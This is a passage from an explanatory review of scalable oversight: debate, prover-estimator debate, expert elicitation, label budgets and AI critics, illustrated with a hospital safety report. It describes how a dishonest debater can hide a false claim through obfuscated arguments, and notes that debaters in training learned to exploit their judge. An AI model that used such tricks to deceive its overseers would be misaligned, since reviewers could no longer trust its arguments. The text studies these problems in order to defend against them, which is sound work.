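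*Confirmation bias* (2025) used the more demanding comparison, called open consultancy, in two studies with human judges. None of the assisted methods did better overall than consulting a strong model. According to the paper, there was also no known published test in which such a method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model. This is a serious objection to using debate with models that developers can trust. It matters less for a model that might deceive them, because consulting it may not produce an honest answer.

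Debate is less dependable when an AI model is the judge. When Carro and colleagues gave judges no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not statistically significant. Their review of other work found that results from training with debate are also mixed. One 2026 study found that it reduced reward hacking, while in another, debaters became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. Supervision may also get harder as models become stronger. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but every method did worse as the supervised system became more capable.

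### Letting the advisers settle it

Debaters have to defend their assigned side even after they have lost the argument. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two AI advisers instead try to reach the right answer together. Each gives an answer with reasons. They then look for the crux, the premise or step they disagree on, and each decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

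Jiang and colleagues used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two advisers was right at first. The judges were two small AI models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, and no people took part.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both advisers argue separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser alone, no judge | 64.6% |

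The new method beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. But debate was a weak baseline here, since a judge who tossed a coin between the two advisers' answers would have been right 50% of the time. The new method also did slightly worse than always taking the stronger adviser's first answer. In each pair, the same adviser was stronger on all three question sets, so a developer could probably have identified it in advance.

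The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little. It accepted 605 of the 607 answers on which the advisers agreed, whether or not those answers were right, so the results mostly measure how often two models persuade each other of the truth. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest, and they warn that two models can agree on a wrong answer. The reviewer of the hospital report would learn that two AI advisers had come to agree, but would have little independent evidence that the report was sound.

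Experiments by Carro and colleagues give another reason to be cautious when models agree. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Advisers built on different models may therefore be safer than copies of the same one.

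### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate works only if the critic can find the false claim. A dishonest defender can prevent this by splitting a false conclusion into so many plausible claims that neither side can tell which one is false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this problem with a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that it is prime can divide the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and say that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The critic knows this but can only guess which one, and if the guess is right, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten more. The chance that the critic guesses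 right three times in a row is one in a thousand.

The judge will probably see a critic challenge a claim that turns out to be true, as also happens when a dishonest critic attacks a sound argument. In both cases, the critic can only insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, and almost every step the judge checks is correct.

This trick would be easy to ban, but the problem also arose when people debated physics questions in earlier experiments. A safety report could contain the same kind of argument without any intent to deceive, if its conclusion rests on hundreds of plausible assumptions and one of them is wrong. Iterated amplification has a similar weakness, because the reviewer may split a question into others that the model can't answer.

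### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is to have the critic give probabilities. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, until a person judges the last one. The prover gains only if it is right about the direction of the error, and it gains more when the error is larger.

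Suppose the prover splits a false conclusion into five claims, one of which is false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each claim an 80% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says 80% is too low, it gains 0.2 when the claim is true and loses 0.8 when it is false. Its expected gain is

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

The prover also gets zero for saying that 80% is too high, so it gains nothing from obfuscation. The estimator can still put the probability of the whole conclusion near zero, because it knows that one of the five claims is false.

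The protection has a price, since the estimator can also defeat a correct argument by doubting many of its parts a little. The method therefore guarantees a reward for honest provers only if they can answer every question that their argument raises, and if the argument is stable. Stability means that

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where ε is the largest chance that any one part is wrong, and a small ρ means a robust argument. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 20 claims to be true, ρ is 20, because a 1% chance of error in each could add up to a 20% chance that one of them is wrong.

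The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With three levels, it is on the order of 64 for ρ = 4 and 8,000 for ρ = 20. The limit on the estimator's computation also contains a factor that grows from about 33,000 for five claims per split to about 10¹⁸ for 20, so each split must have few claims.

The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so some true conclusions will never pass. For the hospital report, this is safer than accepting a false conclusion. The guarantee also applies to average rewards, not to the verdict in each debate. It assumes that training finds the best strategies and that the person's final judgement is correct, and systematic errors in human judgement remain an open problem.

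The proof is recent, and an earlier version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026. They report no experiments, so the result is not evidence that the method works with real language models.

### Specialists who can only rule an answer out

Sometimes nobody can split the task, but different people know different parts of the subject. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the heart is not the problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how developers can use such answers to measure a model's accuracy without knowing the correct answers.

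Suppose the hospital's agent failed in 100 tests, and a model has blamed each failure on one of four components. For each failure, the developer picks one of four engineers at random and asks whether their component was at fault. A "yes" gives an ordinary label. A "no" rules out one option, and the developer checks whether the model had chosen it. With K options,

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of the model's answers that match the ruled-out option

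There are three wrong options, and the engineer rules out each of them equally often, so each wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of matching the ruled-out option. If 10% of the model's answers match, then 30% are wrong, and the model's accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. Yin and colleagues write the same formula using the share of answers that avoid the ruled-out option, as 3 × 0.90 − 2 = 0.70.

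Ruling out an option gives less information than naming the right one. To be as precise as n ordinary labels, a developer needs

n × (1 + (K − 2) / accuracy)

of the weaker ones. In the example, that is 386 instead of 100. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it would be 7,100.

The formula also magnifies specialists' mistakes. If the engineer responsible for the faulty component wrongly denies the fault 10% of the time, and the engineers make no other mistakes, the estimate falls from 70% to about 64%. If the failure came from two components that work separately but not together, all four engineers might say "no", leaving the formula with no correct option to measure against.

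Yin and colleagues simulated human specialists' answers using questions with known keys, and the simulated answers always ruled out a wrong option. On four standard benchmarks, one of which they ran in two ways, the average estimate from ruled-out options alone came within about four points of the model's accuracy on the full set. Single estimates were much less reliable. On MMLU-Pro, they varied between runs by a standard deviation of 12.5 points, compared with 1.7 for ordinary labels. Combining ruled-out options with some ordinary labels gave steadier estimates.

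The team also used the weak labels to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. But the team tried two versions of the score and reported whichever did better, which favours the method.

In the simulations, the arithmetic works when specialists are always right, but it is still unknown whether real specialists make few enough mistakes. Even with perfect answers from specialists, the method only estimates how often a model is right across many questions. The hospital can't use it to determine whether a particular report is right unless the specialist consulted happens to confirm or rule out the answer.

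### What splits cleanly

A judgement splits cleanly when people can judge each part without seeing the others, and when they know how the parts combine. It helps if a few mistakes leave the conclusion unchanged. Different questions about the hospital report meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Question | Does it split? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do the figures match the logs? | yes | reviewers can check each figure alone |
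| Is a mathematical proof in the report valid? | yes | a program can check every step |
| Do most trials favour the dose alarm? | mostly | a few misjudged trials won't change the majority |
| Do the safeguards work together? | poorly | the flaw may lie between two parts |
| Did the developer omit an important test? | poorly | no page contains the missing test |
| Is the overall risk low enough? | only in part | someone still has to weigh the evidence |

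A proof needs every step to be right, which makes it unstable in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' sense, but this doesn't matter if a computer checks the steps without error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future methods might use Lean for mathematical claims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on a lot of noisy evidence. It isn't clear how many important claims fit either group.

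Safeguards can fail in combination even if every chapter about them is accurate. One chapter might show that the agent can't exceed the maximum daily dose in a single order, and another that it repeats an order when a delivery fails. If the agent mistakes a late delivery for a failed one, the patient could receive two doses. A fixed split by chapter would probably miss this problem, because a reviewer who reads only one of these chapters has no reason to object. Debate could expose it if the critic reads both.

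Weighing the evidence is even harder. Point-by-point checks hardly helped lawyers agree on whether an answer was relevant, and Bowkis and colleagues expect similar trouble when people combine many uncertain results into one estimate of risk. Splitting the report would let the hospital's reviewer check far more of the evidence in a day, but they would still have to decide how much the evidence proves.

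## How can more reliable judgements be drawn from a few experts?

After the hospital has split its safety report into parts, someone still has to decide how much the evidence proves, and perhaps only three or four people know enough to do it. Averaging so few judgements removes little random error, but the hospital can choose the order in which the experts work, how much each opinion counts and what help they get.

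### Label first, discuss later

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report from the information company Thomson Reuters, recommend a workflow for expert labelling that they have found effective in practice. Its main steps are:

1. **Recruit narrow specialists.** An experienced cardiologist may not be able to judge an answer about radiology.
2. **Repair the guideline.** The project lead checks the written instructions for common faults, such as ambiguous definitions and unclear rating scales. A study they cite found at least one such fault in 77% of the guidelines it examined.
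3. **Run a pilot.** The experts separately label a small batch with many awkward cases, compare their answers, and help revise the guideline.
4. **Label the full set independently.**
5. **Measure agreement, then discuss only the disputed items.** If two experts can't agree, a neutral third one decides.

The pilot is meant to test the instructions, and *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) warns that the pilot's purpose is not to produce usable labels.

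Experts need to label items independently before discussing them, because they influence each other. Suppose three experts are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items. If they label separately and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 90% of the time, and their disagreements show which items are difficult. If they discuss each item before labelling it, and two of them defer to whoever speaks first, all three labels reflect one expert's judgement. The group is then right only 80% of the time, and there are no disagreements to show which items are difficult.

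Discussion is still useful after experts have judged separately, because one often sees something that another missed. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled examples separately, then discussed their disagreements and resolved nearly all of them. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% changed in the same direction, apparently because one expert had overlooked a contradiction.

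But discussing only disputed items can't correct mistakes that the experts share. If two experts each mislabel 10 of 100 yes-or-no items, and discussion always settles a dispute correctly, the result depends on how much their mistakes overlap:

| Mistakes in common | Items to discuss | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (typical if independent) | 18 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The discussion is shortest when it achieves least. A developer should therefore also send some of the undisputed items to an outside expert.

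### The Delphi method and Cooke's classical model

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to get the benefits of discussion without the social pressure. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts can then revise their own. This usually continues for two or more rounds. For example, a junior engineer who knows of a fault can change the others' minds without contradicting a senior colleague in public.

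When experts revise their answers after a first round, they may move towards the middle simply because it is the middle. If four experts put the risk of a serious failure at 1% and a fifth puts it at 20%, a final consensus of 2% could mean that the fifth expert was wrong or just gave in. The facilitator should keep the first-round answers and ask for a reason with every revision.

Cooke's classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, doesn't aim for consensus. It weights experts by their performance on test questions from their own field, to which the organiser knows the answers and they don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, middle and high estimate, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Over ten questions, the true value should fall below the low estimate about 0.5 times, between the low and middle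 estimates 4.5 times, between the middle and high ones 4.5 times, and above the high one 0.5 times. As Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, explains, the method measures the departure from this pattern with

T = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell in each of the four ranges, and p is the share that should have. The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges.

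Suppose three engineers answer ten test questions about error rates in hospital software. The informativeness scores here are made up:

| Engineer | Where the ten true values fell | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 59% |
| B | 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 41% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.4% |

C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them. The hospital then asks the experts how likely its drug-ordering agent is to cause more than 50 harmful errors in a year. A says 20%, B says 10% and C says 1%. The combined answer is about 10% with equal weights and 16% with Cooke's weights, which give very little weight to C, the overconfident engineer. The full method can also drop experts whose calibration is below a cut-off.

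### How well does weighting work?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. It used 80% of each study's questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combined forecasts. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Forecasts using Cooke's weights had slightly lower calibration scores than equally weighted forecasts (0.43 on average, against 0.54) but were more informative.

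Weighting experts and combining their full ranges reduced the error of single best estimates by 39% compared with averaging the experts' middle estimates. Cooke and colleagues report a 65% reduction, but their figure is an error ratio of 1.65, which corresponds to 39% (1 − 1/1.65). Combining the ranges with equal weights gives a ratio of 1.46, or a 32% reduction. So most of the gain came from asking experts how uncertain they were, and weighting the experts unequally removed only about 12% of the remaining error.

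Ranges help because they show which experts are unsure. In one exercise, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella. Their middle estimates averaged 533, while the middle of their combined forecast was close to the true number, 200. But averaging the ends of the experts' ranges can be a poor way to combine them. If one expert is confident that a value lies between 0 and 1 and another that it lies between 10 and 11, the result is 5 to 6, which both consider almost impossible.

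Critics doubt that a few test questions can identify the better experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. It also cites evidence that weighting experts equally often works about as well as weighting them by their test performance. The standard number of test questions is ten. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) accept that ten questions can reveal only large differences, but they say such differences are usually present.

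Related questions make the problem worse. If several of the hospital's test questions concern the same winter, one flu outbreak could make a good engineer miss them all. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the questions were related. In his baseline estimates, the 18 to 21 test questions in three real studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

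The scoring may also favour Cooke's method, because it rewards the same two qualities that determine the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this objection to an earlier comparison. That comparison was also flawed because it used the same questions to set the weights and to test them. When *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) used a different score on an older set of 45 studies, another way of combining forecasts beat Cooke's more often than not.

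Equal weights therefore seem safer when a developer has only a few closely related test questions, but asking experts for ranges is worthwhile in either case. Choosing experts by reputation is a poor substitute for testing them. Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

### Test questions when nobody knows the answer

The hospital can test its engineers on past errors, though not on next year's. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the organiser tested experts on past changes in food prices before asking about future ones. In AI safety, an organiser could show experts only the pre-release test results of an older model and ask them to predict how often it misbehaved after release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have measured this for several kinds of misbehaviour.

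Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, tested research questions in a similar way. Mao had AI systems write questions about astronomy using only papers published before a cut-off date, then checked what later papers found. One question challenged a report that a distant planet had very little water, and three later analyses refuted that report. The same approach could test whether experts can tell which findings will hold up, if they don't already know the outcome.

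But someone has to decide what the later papers showed. Two people who classified the outcomes separately agreed little (kappa 0.17). Leading AI models agreed with each other much more (0.60), but they agreed little with one of the two people, a professional annotator (0.17 to 0.26). Questions about prices or error counts make better tests because their answers need less interpretation.

Developers can also create test questions with known answers by planting errors, as Bowkis and colleagues propose for research papers. But experts who judge past models or planted errors well may not judge a much more capable system well. Disagreements about values, such as whether a safe but cold reply is acceptable, have no correct answer to test against. Repeating some items would show whether an expert is consistent, but not whether their standard is right.

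### Many cheap labels or a few good ones?

A developer with a fixed budget must also decide how much of the labelling to give to experts. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, compared the options by training a model on cheap labels first and correct ones second. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a cheap one 10 cents. The best mixture depended on the budget:

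| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap labels, as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With little money, a developer can't buy enough correct labels to teach the model the task, so many cheap, rough labels work better. Once the model has learned roughly what the task is, more cheap labels add little and correct ones are worth their price. With a budget of $257, 90% of the labels were cheap ones, but they took only about half of the money.

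The cheap labels came from a small AI model, so the exact budgets may not apply to human annotators. Stronger models also needed fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a version of MMLU with only ten examples, which is a reason to pay for better labels rather than more of them. But that test measured knowledge the model already had, and a developer teaching it something new might need many more examples.

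A similar trade-off applies when labels are for testing. Suppose cheap annotators cost $1 each and share a bias of half a point, experts cost $50 each and have no bias, and both have a random error of one point. With $100, the expected squared error is 0.26 for 100 cheap labels and 0.50 for two expert labels. With $1,000, it is 0.25 for cheap labels and 0.05 for expert labels. Experts become the better choice at about $200, because buying more labels reduces random error but not the cheap annotators' shared bias.

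Developers can do better still by choosing which items the better judges see. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, an AI rater checked the facts in 1,918 AI-written sentences. It was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of online workers was right 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving the workers only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, with human labels for just 15% of the set.

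This works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong. An AI rater that is confidently wrong about a dangerous output would never pass it to a person. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between several AI models to decide where experts should spend their time, but this would also miss mistakes that all the models share.

### AI reviewers as assistants

An AI assistant can also point out possible flaws and leave the decision to the expert. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's test of this approach with CriticGPT, a model that writes comments on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs and described each one, so the team knew what a good review should find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, although the contractors had a median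 of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on each program.

CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist than contractors working alone. Contractors who started from its comments and deleted the bad ones wrote much more thorough reviews than unaided contractors. They reported fewer false bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than unaided contractors.

The team then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second reviewer who saw its comments agreed 24% of the time that the answer had a serious problem. Second reviewers who did not see comments gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

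Newer models can find serious flaws in scientific papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticism, compared with 48.2% for the best human review. However, its individual criticisms were less often correct, and AI reviews overlapped with each other much more than human ones did. In one case from the scientists' comments in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI reviewer found that numbers in a paper were in the wrong order, which produced a physiologically impossible value.

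AI reviewers did less well in another test, reported in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*. Researchers altered 133 accepted AI papers, and changes that undermined a paper's soundness affected the automated reviewers' scores no more than superficial edits did. An AI reviewer can evidently criticise a paper well without judging it reliably overall, which is a reason to leave the verdict to a person.

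False alarms waste experts' time and can lead them to ignore the tool. OpenAI reports that it let its AI code reviewer miss somewhat more bugs to keep its comments trustworthy, because developers bypass noisy tools. By late 2025 the tool reviewed every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code, and more than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025). Those reactions show how developers felt about the comments but don't measure how many bugs the tool missed. It may be better to accept more false alarms when checking a hospital's drug orders, because a missed flaw could kill someone.

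### When help makes experts worse

Experts may also trust the assistant too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers chose the errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real tool would mislead doctors.

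Experts may also gain less than others from good suggestions. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists.

Raters' accuracy depends on what the AI assistant shows them. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help on the sentences where the AI was least confident. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better than unaided raters when the AI was right, but significantly worse when it was wrong. When raters saw only search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and didn't fall on those it had misjudged.

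With this kind of help, the combined system was 91.3% accurate, two percentage points more than with unaided raters. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since the unaided ratings were from an earlier round and many raters could have taken part in both. In a later round, raters who had become more skilled no longer benefited from the quotations, and seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. The raters were online workers, but experts start with more skill, so this kind of help may not keep working for them either.

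The best available design is probably to record the expert's own judgement first, then show the expert specific possible flaws in it, with the evidence for each. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order when people labelled texts for clues about the speaker. On texts where the AI and the original annotators often disagreed, the original labels were usually right, but for many categories the annotators had missed about half of the examples. The AI found some of the missed examples, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian. People who miss examples need help noticing them more than they need a second verdict.

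### When experts still disagree

After independent labelling and discussion, some disagreements will remain. The developer can adjudicate, which means choosing one label, or keep all the views in the data. The right choice depends on why the experts disagree:

| Cause | Best response |
|---|---|
| One expert overlooked something | correct the label |
| The guideline is ambiguous | repair it and label again |
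| The item lacks necessary information | add it, or remove the item |
| Nobody knows the answer yet | record the uncertainty |
| The experts have different values | keep the views and their reasons |

Adjudication is right for questions of fact, but the decision should depend on evidence rather than votes. In Humanity's Last Exam, a majority vote would have overruled some correct answers because only one reviewer knew of the paper that confirmed them. If nobody can settle a question, it is better to mark it "uncertain", as HLE-Verified does, than to force a label.

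A majority label also hides risk. If all ten experts call one answer safe, while six call another safe and four call it dangerous, both answers get the label "safe". A developer who wants to block anything that at least a fifth of experts consider dangerous can block the second answer only if the individual labels have been kept. Keeping them takes almost no extra effort, even when training needs a single label.

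Disagreement caused by poor instructions is easily mistaken for a real difference of opinion. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot examples to fix its guideline before five people labelled each item. All five gave different labels only about 1% of the time, and the paper treats this as evidence that the remaining disagreements came from real borderline cases. This is weak evidence, because with five equally common labels, random answers would all differ only 3.8% of the time. Asking the annotators for their reasons would be a better check.

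Experts' reasons matter even more when there are few experts, because a few labels can't represent the range of opinion in a profession. If one of three randomly chosen psychiatrists calls a reply unsafe, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all psychiatrists who would agree runs from about 1% to 91%. The three psychiatrists' explanations can still show that one cares most about avoiding harm and another about whether the person will seek help. A developer can then ask a larger group how to weigh those two concerns.

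A chatbot still has to give one reply, so someone must choose between these values. A neutral adjudicator can do this to set a consistent rule, as long as the developer presents the result as a policy and not as the correct answer. With the hospital's report, the experts might agree on every fact but still disagree about how much risk to patients is acceptable. The hospital's managers should then see both positions, because they have to answer for the decision.
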